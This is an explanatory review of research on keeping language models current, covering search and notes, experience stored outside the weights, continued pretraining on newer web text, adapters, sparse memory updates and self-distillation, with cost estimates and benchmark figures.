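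Cipollone and colleagues found that how close each version was to a model's cutoff did not explain the decline. A more likely reason is that people have written less code for recent versions. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that accuracy on medical guidelines fell in roughly a straight line as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. It offers a similar explanation, that older guidelines have had more time to collect citations and so appear more often in training data.

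This weakens the case that learning after release would keep a model completely up to date. The most recent year is always the least documented, so a model that learned from every day's news would still have fewer documents about last month than about 2015.

If a function has changed, a model may not search for the new version, because it already has an answer that was right for the old one. Cipollone and colleagues point out that the outdated call may even run, so no error message appears. They tested models without tools, so the effect on coding agents is inferred, not measured. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tested agents with tools on repairing crashes in the Linux operating system. Gemini 3 Pro did better on bugs from before its cutoff, by about 7% on one measure of success and 23% on the other, but published fixes for the older bugs may have been in its training data.

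### Skills that should not go stale

A frozen model's abilities don't fade, so its arithmetic, grammar and general reasoning shouldn't go out of date. However, its skills could work less well on new material.

The best evidence that a model's skills don't go out of date comes from LibEvoBench, where models used stable functions equally well in old and new library versions. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports no visible decline on recent exams. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, found that 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions from sources newer than their cutoff, although GPT-5.4 had only three such questions. In competitive programming, *InteractBench* (2026) found that performance changed gradually with the age of the problems, with no sudden drop.

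Results on live medical cases look worse. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on cases published after their cutoff than on the full set, but the largest drop was about 4%. Some of the drop is probably due to contamination, where older test cases appeared in the training data and inflated the scores on them. Some may also reflect outdated knowledge, since real cases may depend on a new drug or guideline, while exams mostly cover settled knowledge.

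None of these tests measures arithmetic or grammar separately. Thomas and colleagues included calculations from company reports among their twelve datasets, but those reports end in 2019, well before the training cutoff of any model they tested. The claim that basic skills keep their value therefore rests mostly on indirect results and on the fact that the weights don't change, which is a good reason to believe it.

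### Notes instead of new weights

Search finds what other people have written down, but it can't find what a model worked out earlier unless the model wrote that down too. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, argues that writing it down is enough. After finishing a task, the model would write a few short notes that always stay in its context, and longer documentation that it can open when needed. The author already does a version of this in software projects.

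The essay roughly estimates how long a model could keep adding notes to its context. If half of a million-token context is reserved for the current task and each task adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes, ten tasks a day would fill the other half in 50 days. By then the company may have released a better model, which can inherit the notes and condense them. If the model could write 1,000 tokens a day instead of 10,000, the space would last more than a year.

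The author concedes that the results are not very good yet because models write poor notes and use them badly. One model kept bringing up a note about apples whenever it could. The proposal also leaves general ability to the next generation of models.

Condensing experience also loses information, and how much depends on the task. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) measured how well agents continue a task from a summary of their work so far. On information-search tasks, success fell from 52.9% when the summary came a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it came three quarters of the way through. On coding tasks, it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. This is probably because a coding agent's progress is saved in the files it has edited, whereas a searching agent's progress exists only in the text that the summary replaces.

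A more systematic approach is to have software rewrite a model's instructions. One model does the work, another proposes changes to the instructions based on its mistakes, and the system keeps the changes if scores improve. This can cause catastrophic forgetting even though the weights stay the same. In *From a Prompt to Repertoires*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) improved one set of instructions for using software tools, then for financial questions, then for biology. After the biology stage, the score on financial questions had fallen by 25.1 points because the rewriting had overwritten useful advice.

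Liu and colleagues fixed most of this by keeping several sets of instructions. Their system tests each rewrite on examples that the old version handled. If the rewrite hurts performance on those examples too much, the system tries improving another set, and if that fails it starts a new one. A selector chooses a set for each request. This cut the loss on financial questions to 1.6 points. Forgetting comes from overwriting old lessons with new ones, which can happen in a text file as well as in a network.

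### Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning

Notes help only if the model reads and follows them. In *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) also store experience outside the weights, but they use it to change the model's choices directly.

After each attempt at a task, a language model reviews what happened and gives every step a score. The system stores the situation, the action and the value of what followed. When the agent next meets a similar situation, the software retrieves the most similar past cases and averages their value, V. It also averages the value of those in which the agent took a particular action a, which gives Q(a). The difference is the advantage of that action, A(a) = Q(a) − V. The software then adjusts the model's own score for the action, z(a):

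z′(a) = z(a) + β · A(a)

The constant β sets how much weight past experience gets relative to the model's initial scores. In one task, the agent had to find customer reviews in the administration pages of an online shop. The model initially scored the "Catalog" menu at 0.90 and "Marketing" at 0.70, but the reviews were under Marketing. Adjusting for past experience changed the scores to 0.40 and 1.40, so the agent chose Marketing.

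Li and colleagues tested this on WebArena, a set of working imitation websites, and gave the agent five attempts at each task. On the fifth attempt, an agent without memory succeeded 36.3% of the time. An agent with transcripts of its earlier attempts in context reached 43.0%, and one using Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning reached 51.4%.

The paper's method cost $290, against about $9,900 for WebRL, a rival that changes the model's weights by reinforcement learning. It also succeeded on 60.0% of a smaller set of tasks held back from WebRL's training, against 46.1% for WebRL. But Li and colleagues ran their method on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas WebRL started from a different base model, the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B.

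They also ran a fairer test, with the same Llama model for both methods and separate training and test tasks. The untrained model succeeded 12.7% of the time. Their method, which stores experience, reached 40.9% for $200, and WebRL, which changes the weights, reached 46.1%. Storing experience therefore gave about 84% of WebRL's improvement for 2% of the money, which would often be the better deal for a business with a limited budget.

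The two figures also cover different things. The $9,900 is an estimate for training only, based on renting 16 Nvidia H200 chips for 154 hours at $64 an hour for all 16. The $290 is the cost of running the agent, which cost $200 to run without memory, so learning added only $90. But retrieving and weighing past experience costs something every time the agent works, while a trained model has its lessons built in. If the extra $90 recurred with each repeat of the benchmark, and the trained model cost nothing extra to run, WebRL's training would pay for itself after about 110 repeats.

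Some of the weight-training results came from poorly chosen settings. In the text adventure game *Zork 1*, with the same Qwen model for both methods, Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning averaged 42.1 points and standard reinforcement learning 16.2. When the researchers tried other settings, standard reinforcement learning averaged 40.7, which nearly closed the gap. But it needed 3,200 plays of the game to do so, compared with 50 for Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning.

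The method suits repetitive work where success is easy to recognise and a short text can describe the situation. Li and colleagues expect it to do badly where the important patterns are hard to put into words, such as positions on a chessboard. The websites in the experiments did not change, so the experiments tested how well an agent learns a new site, not how well it keeps up with a changing one. If the shop moved its reviews to another menu, the old memories would presumably mislead the agent until newer ones outweighed them.

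### Sending a text every time, or training it in once

A firm that wants a model to know its 100,000-word manual can put the manual into the context of every request or train it into the weights once. At three quarters of a word per token, the manual is about 133,000 tokens. If the provider charges $3 per million input tokens, including the manual adds $0.40 to each request.

Providers can save the model's intermediate calculations for the manual and reuse them, so they can discount repeated text. At an assumed discount of 90%, a request costs $0.04. The discount applies only while the calculations are saved, so a firm that sends one request a day would pay the full price each time. Using search to pick out the 2,000 most relevant words lowers the cost to $0.008 a request, but the search may pick the wrong ones.

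For the price of training, Li and colleagues give two useful figures, both for Llama 3.1 70B. Training it on worked examples cost $640, and the complete reinforcement learning run cost about $9,900. Neither was for teaching a manual, so they serve as a low and a high guess. If F is the cost of training and c the cost of supplying the text with one request, training wins after F/c requests:

| How the manual reaches the model | Cost per request | Training costs $640 | Training costs $9,900 |
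|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text, full price | $0.40 | 1,600 requests | about 25,000 |
| Whole text, 90% discount | $0.04 | 16,000 requests | about 250,000 |
| 2,000 words found by search | $0.008 | 80,000 requests | about 1.2 million |

An AI agent may call the model 50 times in one task, so 16,000 requests cover only 320 tasks. A busy firm could run that many in a week.

But this calculation favours training, because it assumes that the firm's own version of the model costs no more to run than the standard one. If it costs s more per request, the break-even point becomes F/(c − s), and if s is more than $0.04, training never becomes cheaper than the discounted context. Li and colleagues' rental price is $4 an hour for each chip. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, needs about 140 gigabytes of memory just to load, so a private copy takes at least two H200s. These cost $192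 a day even if nobody uses them, the same as sending the manual 4,800 times at the discounted price. The firm would save the ordinary usage fees, and an adapter on a shared model would avoid much of the expense, but training will rarely save a small customer money.

The manual will probably also change. With the context method, the firm replaces the file and pays for one full-price reading. With training, it pays F again, so if the manual changes every month, training has to recoup F within the month to be cheaper. A model can also quote a manual in its context, but may misremember one it was trained on. Training makes more sense for something that every request needs and that rarely changes, such as a house style.

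### How much staleness search leaves

Current products search far better than the setup in Daily Oracle, which ran one keyword search and returned five shortened articles. They can search several times, read whole pages and detect when sources disagree. If a fact has been published and the model can detect that it needs it, search probably removes nearly all of the staleness.

The loss that remains with search and notes comes mainly from facts the model doesn't look up, as with the altered library functions, and from searches that return old pages. Even without search, the best models scored 92% to 94% as high on changing functions as on stable ones, so the gap was already modest. Models may also read new material slightly less well, if Dai and colleagues are right about outdated representations.

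These are test scores, and converting them into money takes a guess. In the worked example from the previous section, staleness was a quarter of the yearly loss, and perfect continual learning at no cost cut the yearly bill from $1.73 billion to $1.50 billion. Search would cut the bill to $1.56 billion if it removed three quarters of the staleness, or to $1.62 billion if it removed half. Continual learning would then save a further $60 million to $120 million a year, or 1% to 2% of the company's $6 billion gross profit.

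Search can supply knowledge of the wider world, which other people write about. But how one laboratory prepares its slides may not be in any document, in which case a search cannot find it until the model, or someone working with it, writes it down.

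## Experiments in updating an existing model with newer data

Search and notes help a frozen model without changing its weights. A developer can also continue pretraining the model on newer text, but the usual worry is catastrophic forgetting.

There was already some reason to think the worry was exaggerated. According to *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, Ibrahim and colleagues showed in 2024 that models of up to 10 billion weights could be trained on new collections of text with almost no loss of performance on the old ones. They mixed in a little of the original text and raised the learning rate again, which increased how much the weights changed after each batch of text. However, their collections differed more in source and quality than in date.

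### Six models and sixteen months of newer text

Öncel and colleagues tested updating six open-weight models with ordinary web text from after their cutoffs, the case that matters for staleness. The models had 1 to 8 billion weights and included two sizes of OLMo 2 (the predecessor of Olmo 3), three of Meta's Llama 3 models and Google's Gemma 3 1B. Gemma's cutoff was August 2024 and the others' was December 2023. The new text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for educational value, and ran from March 2024 to June 2025, with a later start for Gemma. One training set held the 6 billion tokens with the highest quality ratings. The other used a slightly lower quality threshold and held 40 billion tokens.

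The researchers tested the models on Daily Oracle, whose questions are made from each day's news, and split the questions at each model's cutoff. They scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages performance over each possible answer, so a model cannot do well by giving the same answer every time. If half the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no", a model that always answers "yes" is right 50% of the time but gets an F1 score of 0.33.

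After the update, the score on events after the cutoff rose by 0.043 on average, and five of the six models improved. The score on older events rose too, by 0.027.

| Model | Pretraining tokens per weight | Change on events after the cutoff | Change on events before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 555 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,870 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2,000 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
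| OLMo 2 1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,800 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The gains were modest. In the best case, OLMo 2 7B went from 54% to 63% on yes-or-no questions about events after its cutoff. Llama 3.1 8B went from 64% to 66%, which closed little of the gap to the 74% it had scored on older events. For most models, the reported score is the best from several learning rates, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they are. Scores also varied by up to 1.5 percentage points in repeat runs of two models.

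Some of the gain does not come from knowledge of particular events. The researchers also wrote questions from pages published after the training text ended, so the models could not have read about the events. Scores on these questions rose by 0.028 on average, about two thirds of the main gain. Öncel and colleagues attribute this to more current background knowledge, which helps the models guess what happened next. That is plausible, but the models may also have become better at this kind of question, for example by repeating one answer less often. Consistent with this, F1 on yes-or-no questions rose more than accuracy for both OLMo 2 models.

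### What the averages hide

The models' general ability hardly changed. Every model's average score on thirteen standard tests, in areas such as common sense, science and arithmetic, stayed within 0.01 of its starting value. Scores on individual tests changed more: OLMo 2 7B lost six points on a test of common sense and four on arithmetic, but made up for these losses on other tests.

There was forgetting underneath the gains on news questions as well. The researchers compared each model's answers before and after the update, one question at a time. On yes-or-no questions about events before its cutoff, OLMo 2 1B corrected 20.0% of the answers and spoiled 12.3%, for a net gain of 7.7 points. Across 191 such comparisons, with different models, learning rates and training sets, the two rates rose together along a line:

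share spoiled = 0.60 × share corrected + 0.025

On this line, an update helps overall only if it corrects more than about 6% of the answers, and 82% of the comparisons showed a net gain. No setting produced a lot of learning with almost no forgetting, probably because many facts share the same weights.

The line probably overstates how much knowledge the models lost. A model that gets 55% of yes-or-no questions right is guessing on many of them, and a guess can flip even if the model has lost no facts. The exact rates also need some caution, because the net gains in this breakdown don't always match the accuracy figures elsewhere in the paper. For OLMo 2 7B on older yes-or-no questions, the net gain is 16.7 points in the breakdown but about seven in the accuracy figures.

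The learning rate matters a great deal, and the best value depends on the test. Öncel and colleagues trained Gemma at nine rates between 0.000001 and 0.0003. Its news score peaked at 0.00003 and was below the original model's at the highest rate, but its average on the thirteen general tests was still rising at that rate, having gone from 0.46 to 0.52. Within that average, Gemma's score on a set of science questions doubled from 0.43 to 0.86, perhaps because it had trained on educational pages, while its arithmetic score fell from 0.55 to 0.47. The researchers ran the full range of rates on only one small model, so the best values for other models may differ.

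Training on more text helped little. The 40-billion-token set worked no better than the 6-billion-token set for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma, and only slightly better for OLMo 2 1B. Seven passes over the smaller set barely improved Gemma's scores over a single pass. For the two models tracked during training, scores levelled off within the first third of the run. A large enough adapter matched full training. It took just as long to train but needed less memory, and a developer can remove it if the update goes wrong.

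### What an update of this size costs

Ai2 pretrained OLMo 2 on about 4.2 trillion tokens, so 6 billion tokens is 0.14% of that and 40 billion is about 1%. For a given model, the computing needed is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. If an update needed as much computing per token as Olmo 3's base model did, 6 billion tokens would take about 1,200 GPU-hours, or about $2,400 at $2 an hour.

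The earlier worked example assumed that a refresh costs 1% as much as a new model. That estimate looks too high based on training compute alone, but the compute figures leave out post-training. Öncel and colleagues put the updated OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B through the same post-training as the originals, first on worked examples and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The updated models kept their gains. After training on examples, OLMo 2 averaged 53% on the news questions with the update and 48% without. Training on pairs of answers then helped OLMo 2 a little more and hurt Llama slightly, but two models are too few to tell why.

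So the researchers recommend updating the base model and then repeating the post-training, which may take far more computing than the update. The final post-training runs for Olmo 3 Instruct took about six times as much computing as such an update, and those for Olmo 3 Think took about eighty times as much. A company with a reasoning model would want to avoid repeating its post-training every six weeks.

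It may be possible to update a model directly after post-training. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) reports an experiment that gave the post-trained Gemma 2 9B a short stage of continued pretraining on dated records about people. Its accuracy on questions about a person's current details, asked without mentioning a date, rose from 42% to 98%, and its general ability held up. The result depended partly on the order of the records. A model that saw each person's recent records shuffled later needed 1.8 times as many training steps to replace an old fact as one that saw them in chronological order. However, recalling entries from a set of records is a much narrower task than answering questions about the news, so the 98% is not an estimate of the accuracy a company could expect on general knowledge.

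### Why old pages in new crawls help

Oddly, models trained only on newer text got better at older events. Öncel and colleagues attribute this to repetition. A new crawl of the web mostly revisits known pages, some changed and some not. In the crawls they used, only 30% to 40% of the addresses had never appeared in an earlier one. FineWeb's developers remove duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because removing them everywhere left worse text.

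An update on such a crawl therefore partly repeats the model's earlier training. If a change to the weights helps the model predict a new article but makes it worse at predicting an old encyclopaedia page, the old page turns up in a later batch and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers often mix old training text into the new deliberately, which researchers call replay, but here the crawl already contains old text.

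The researchers did not test the explanation by removing the repeated pages and repeating the experiment. They did test several updates in a row, splitting the new text into three half-years and training Llama 3.2 3B on each in turn. Its score on events before 2024 went from 0.536 to 0.535, so forgetting did not build up, at least over three updates. Its score on the first half of 2025 rose from 0.507 to 0.589, almost the same as after a single update on all the new text (0.591).

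### Eleven years of monthly updates

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, a study done largely at Apple, had found less encouraging results over a longer period. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on a web crawl from May 2013, updated it on each of the 113 later crawls up to July 2024, and tested it about once a year. In their larger runs, the first crawl supplied 110 billion tokens and each update about 3 billion. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, one for roughly every two years of crawls, each on text from all the crawls up to that point.

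The best recipe for web text spent half of each month's tokens on the new crawl and spread the other half evenly over all the earlier ones, with a learning rate that decreased over the years. The continually updated model predicted web text about as well as the series of retrained models, using 440 billion tokens instead of 1.16 trillion, or 2.6 times less computing. It did not beat a newly retrained model that had read the same number of tokens. Its advantage came from staying current, because a model replaced every two years is out of date for most of its life. This is the trade-off in the cost model between the price of an update and the loss from waiting.

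Without the deliberate rehearsal, the model forgot a good deal of the older web text. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that repeated pages are enough to prevent forgetting, because these crawls also repeated pages from month to month. Scale probably explains part of the difference. Over eleven years, the updates contained three times as much text as the original training, compared with 0.14% for OLMo 2, so the weights had far more opportunity to drift.

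The results also depend on what the researchers measured. Predicting a 2014 web page requires matching its style and formatting as well as its facts. When Li, Armandpour and colleagues looked only at proper nouns in Wikipedia, models trained without rehearsal stayed competitive, and the models that scored best on a given month had often been trained on crawls from years later. Later crawls repeat facts that still matter, but not old page layouts.

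They also tried removing pages that repeated across months, the closest test of the rehearsal explanation in these studies. This improved scores on Wikipedia but nearly tripled the excess error on older documentation for NumPy, a long-established programming library. The result isn't conclusive, because the model was getting deliberate rehearsal at the same time, but it suggests that repeats protect rarer subjects most.

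Rehearsal helped with mathematics questions and NumPy, where old pages are still useful, but hurt with PyTorch, a library released in 2016, and with questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. A developer who wants a model to keep up with fast-moving software would therefore choose a different mixture from one who wants it to keep its mathematics. The updated models also did slightly worse on 22 general tests, scoring 49.3 with the recipe that was best for web text, compared with 50.6 for a model retrained on everything.

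### Larger models, and models with little room left

Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, went up to 35 billion weights, but with legal and German text, so they tested a change of subject or language and not of date. Forgetting appeared when they left out rehearsal. Adding old text reduced it and also reduced how much the model learned, because the two compete for the same training budget. Their method decides the mixture as training proceeds, by scoring each passage x as

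score(x) = current error on x − reference error on x

The method scores each passage by comparing the model being updated with a reference model. For new text, the reference is a copy of the model already trained on that text, so a high score means there is still something to learn. For old text, it is the original model, so a high score means the model has forgotten something. The program trains on the highest-scoring half of each pool of passages. When Nvidia's Nemotron 12B was updated with legal text, its scores on general tests fell by 4.9 points, compared with 6.7 points using a fixed 10% share of old text, for the same amount of learning. The method requires training the reference copy first.

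A loss of nearly five points is still much larger than any change in the average scores reported by Öncel and colleagues. The tests differ, so the comparison is loose. But it fits the rehearsal explanation, since a collection of legal documents repeats much less of a model's original training data than a general web crawl does. Bringing a model up to date seems easier than teaching it a new field.

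How much a model can still learn (its plasticity) may depend on how heavily its developer has already trained it. Among the six models in the table, those with more pretraining tokens per weight tended to gain less, with Llama 3.1 8B as the exception. Six models are too few to establish this, and the correlation is not statistically significant. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports the same tendency in other models.

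In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models mainly on English and then taught them Spanish, while penalising any change in the models' predictions on earlier text. A model that had read 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without losing English. The weights of a 6-million-weight model that had read 17,000 tokens per weight were, in effect, full, so it could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. Developers who build on somebody else's model rarely have the original training text, but the paper also found that text generated by the model itself worked about as well for limiting forgetting.

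Small models cost less to run, and developers make up for their size by training them for much longer, up to 60,000 tokens per weight according to Marek and colleagues. This longer training may make the cheapest models to run the hardest to keep current.

The largest models may be much easier to update. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is about 14 tokens per weight, compared with 555 for the least saturated model that Öncel and colleagues tested. If updating depends on spare capacity, experiments on models with a few billion weights understate how well frontier models could be updated. Nobody has published an equivalent test at that size. The comparison is also rough because Kimi K2 uses only a small part of its weights for any one token.

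Regardless of model size, updates with newer web text mostly changed what the model knew and left its abilities about the same. But to teach Kimi K2 to process images and to improve its other skills, Moonshot AI pretrained it on about 15 trillion more tokens of images and text, about as many as in the original run, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how another developer then continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on mostly code. Both developers started from existing weights, which saves some training, but 15 trillion tokens is 2,500 times the 6 billion that were enough to update a model's knowledge.

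## Experiments in learning from use

To pick up one company's habits or get better at a particular job, a model would have to learn from its own work, including the tasks it attempts, the corrections users make and the errors it runs into, rather than from newer web text. Researchers have tried many ways of doing this, mostly on models small enough to train on a few chips.

### Why a stream of small updates is harder than one large update

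Continued pretraining mixes text on thousands of subjects in random order, whereas a model learning from use trains on one task at a time, so each small update shifts its weights towards that task.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how training on a new task can cause catastrophic forgetting. The model computes a·x + b·y from two inputs, x and y. In task A, the right answer is 2 when x = 1 and y = 1. In task B, it is 3 when x = 1 and y = 0. The model has already learned task A with a = 1 and b = 1, and now trains on task B alone. Its first answer is 1, which is too low by 2. Training changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. The input to b is zero, so only a changes, and it rises to 3. The model now gets task B right, but its answer to task A is 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

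The model could solve both tasks, because a = 3 and b = −1 solve them both. Training on the two together finds that solution. Alternating between them also works, since the error on task A after each round of task B falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5 and so on. Rehearsal helps because it trains the model on task A again after task B, which doesn't happen when the model is trained on each task once, in order.

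Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, measured the same trade-off in a real model with 1.3 billion weights. They taught it 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and tested it on those facts and on a separate set of general-knowledge questions. With ordinary training of all the weights and a simple optimiser, the scores (from 0 to 1) depended on the learning rate:

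| Learning rate | Score on the new facts | Score on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At the lowest learning rate, the weights barely changed. With each increase, the model learned more new facts but forgot more old ones, until the highest rate left it unusable.

Lin and colleagues also explain why having few examples makes this worse. A user may state a preference in a single message. To fill a training batch from one fact, the researchers had to reword it 64 times, so the whole batch pushed the weights in nearly the same direction. A batch of web text contains many unrelated passages, whose effects on the weights partly cancel out.

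Feedback from use is also noisy. Suppose an agent can do a job in two ways, one that succeeds 55% of the time and another that succeeds 50% of the time. After 100 attempts at each, the better way will, by chance, appear no better than the other about a quarter of the time. After 10,000 attempts at each, this would almost never happen. A company that updates its model after every 100 attempts will therefore often reinforce the worse way, and waiting for more data makes this mistake less likely.

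A network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that networks trained in the standard way on a long series of tasks gradually got worse at learning new ones, until they did no better than a much simpler network. Resetting a few rarely used units to random values during training largely prevented this. Later evidence from language models is more encouraging. Li, Armandpour and colleagues' model kept pace with retrained ones through eleven years of monthly updates, and the trouble Marek and colleagues found was in small, very heavily trained models.

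*ContinualDrive* (2026) compares small updates with a large one in software that plans a self-driving car's path, rather than in a language model. The researchers updated the planner on one group of driving situations at a time. None of these updates measurably improved the planner when it controlled a simulated car, and in a larger test every final version did worse than the original. Training on all the groups together recovered much of the loss but still didn't beat the original.

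### Adapters, and experience kept in the context

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA, the common kind of adapter, leaves each matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an adapter of rank 32, B has 4,096 rows and 32 columns, and A has 32 rows and 4,096 columns. Training adjusts only A and B, which together hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many as W.

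*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026), a study done largely at Apple, compared two ways for an agent to learn: through an adapter, or by keeping records of its past attempts in the context. The agent, a model with 9 billion weights, was given 109 tasks in four settings: fixing bugs in one Python library, managing files through a set of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and correcting database queries. The tasks in each setting came one after another, so lessons from early tasks could help with later ones. The agent made 16 attempts at a time, and only the attempts it made before learning from a task counted towards the score.

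The adapter learned by a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

| How the agent learned | Average success |
|---|---|
| No learning | 28.8% |
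| Adapter trained by GRPO | 37.0% |
| Records of past attempts in the context | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Records in the context, which need no training, gave most of the gain. Adding the adapter to the best way of choosing those records raised the success rate by only 2.2 points. The adapter did best on the database tasks, the longest of the four streams, where it slightly beat the records (33.1% against 32.7%).

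The adapter also made agents more likely to check their work. Agents with records finished faster because they were already familiar with the environment, but they often skipped these checks. In a task that required splitting an electricity bill between housemates, the agent with records alone succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts. With the adapter as well, it read back its payment requests more often before finishing and succeeded in all 16.

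These conditions favoured training. Each task came with an automatic grader and repeated groups of 16 attempts, whereas an agent doing real work usually gets one attempt and a vague signal of whether it succeeded. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite an experiment on following adversarial instructions in which weight updates beat learning in context, so the ranking depends on the task.

An adapter doesn't prevent forgetting, because its update, BA, changes how the matrix handles every input, not only those in the new lesson. In *LiT* (2026), a model learned eight tasks in sequence. Training randomly chosen individual weights beat LoRA by up to 18.95 points with the same number of trainable weights, and reduced forgetting by up to 91.1%.

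### Updating a few memory slots

If forgetting comes from sharing weights, one remedy is to change only the weights needed to store a new fact. Lin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, used a model in which a memory of one million slots replaces part of one layer. For each token, the model picks the 128 slots that best match the text so far and uses the numbers stored in them, so most slots play no part in most sentences.

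Some slots are busy in nearly every sentence, probably because they help with grammar. Changing those would damage everything, so the method scores each slot i by how specific it is to the new text:

score(i) = (share of the batch's lookups that go to i) × log[(N + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

Here N is the number of batches of ordinary web text in the sample, 1,000, and n(i) is how many of them use slot i. A slot that all 1,000 batches use scores zero, however often the new fact uses it, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. A slot that gets only 0.1% of the lookups but appears in nine of the batches scores about 0.0046. Training changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots.

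After the model had learned the 1,000 trivia facts, its score on the separate general-knowledge questions had fallen by 89% with ordinary training, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the sparse updates. The researchers used the best settings they found for the other methods. For some facts, changing only 25 slots was enough for the model to answer a question about them.

Existing models don't have these memories. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added them to a finished model with half a billion weights by replacing part of three layers. The model then needed training on thousands of general examples before it could write coherent text again. After that it learned new facts quickly. Ordinary training of all the weights taught the model less in the same time and made it worse at arithmetic questions.

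Both studies tested only facts, which search already supplies well. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and say their real aim is for models to learn from mistakes and feedback, for example in coding. It is unknown whether a coding habit would also fit into a few hundred slots. A fact about one person is relevant to few questions, but a habit such as checking one's work should affect nearly everything the model does.

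### Self-distillation

In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has more information. The copy, called the teacher, has a worked example or feedback in its context. The student sees only the question and writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. A lesson from the teacher's context ends up in the student's weights. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) developed a version called SDFT, whose teacher sees worked examples, in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. Another version, SDPO, gives the teacher feedback such as error messages (*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, 2026).

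In early results reported by VentureBeat, SDFT scored 70.2% on science questions, compared with 66.2% for ordinary training on the same skill, and preserved more of the model's earlier knowledge. Self-distillation gets 500 training signals from a 500-token answer, whereas GRPO gets one reward for the whole answer.

It also repeats the teacher's mistakes 500 times. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one model with SDPO and another with GRPO on mathematics, science, using software tools and coding, in that order. After the first stage, SDPO had raised the score on competition mathematics from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. After the fourth, the SDPO model had fallen back to 34.4% on mathematics and, on using tools, to 9.9%, far below its starting score. The GRPO model finished above its starting score in every category.

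Part of the problem was that continually updating the teacher to follow the student fed errors back into the student. The performance of one such version fell to near zero after the third subject. When the researchers trained on mathematics alone, updating the teacher only every ten steps avoided much of the damage. Performance suffered most on subjects that were moderately similar to the one in training. This fits the toy example, in which tasks A and B interfered because they shared a weight but needed different values for it. Very different subjects probably share fewer weights, and very similar ones probably need the same change.

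SDPO also did poorly in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, averaging a success rate of 27.1%, slightly lower than with no learning. Self-distillation seems good for teaching one skill quickly but risky over a long series of updates.

### Fast and slow weights, and training during a request

Some researchers try to get both quick learning and stability by letting different weights change at different speeds. For example, Nested Learning, a design Google researchers proposed in 2025, updates parts of a network on different schedules. The idea resembles a theory from memory research, cited in *RADE* (2026), that people learn single episodes quickly and build general knowledge from them slowly.

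Suppose a fast weight moves halfway towards each day's new value and a slow weight moves 1% of the way. One unusual day moves the fast weight halfway to the new value but barely changes the slow weight. If the new pattern lasts for 100 days, the slow weight moves 63% of the way. A user's odd request would therefore have little lasting effect, while a permanent change in the user's work would be learned. But the slow weight also loses 63% of its old value over those 100 days, so it still forgets whatever stops appearing, only more slowly. Google presented its demonstration model, Hope, as a proof of concept.

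Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while it reads a request. The model predicts each part of the request, and the system uses the error to adjust the weights before the model reads on. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a comparison of eight methods led from the University of California, Berkeley, included a version that updated weights in seven layers and discarded the changes after each request. In predicting whether a company's share price would rise after its annual report, the model's accuracy averaged 46.9% and never clearly rose or fell from its starting level.

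The result is unsurprising, because the system discards the changes and every request starts with the same weights. This kind of test-time training may help a model handle a long document. To make the learning last, the system would have to keep the changes, and keeping them would cause the same forgetting as any other series of small updates.

### Models that edit their own weights

A model can also help determine how its weights change. In 2025, *Self-Adapting Language Models* described SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training examples and chooses its own training settings, and ordinary training then changes the weights. MIT News reported that SEAL improved question answering by nearly 15%.

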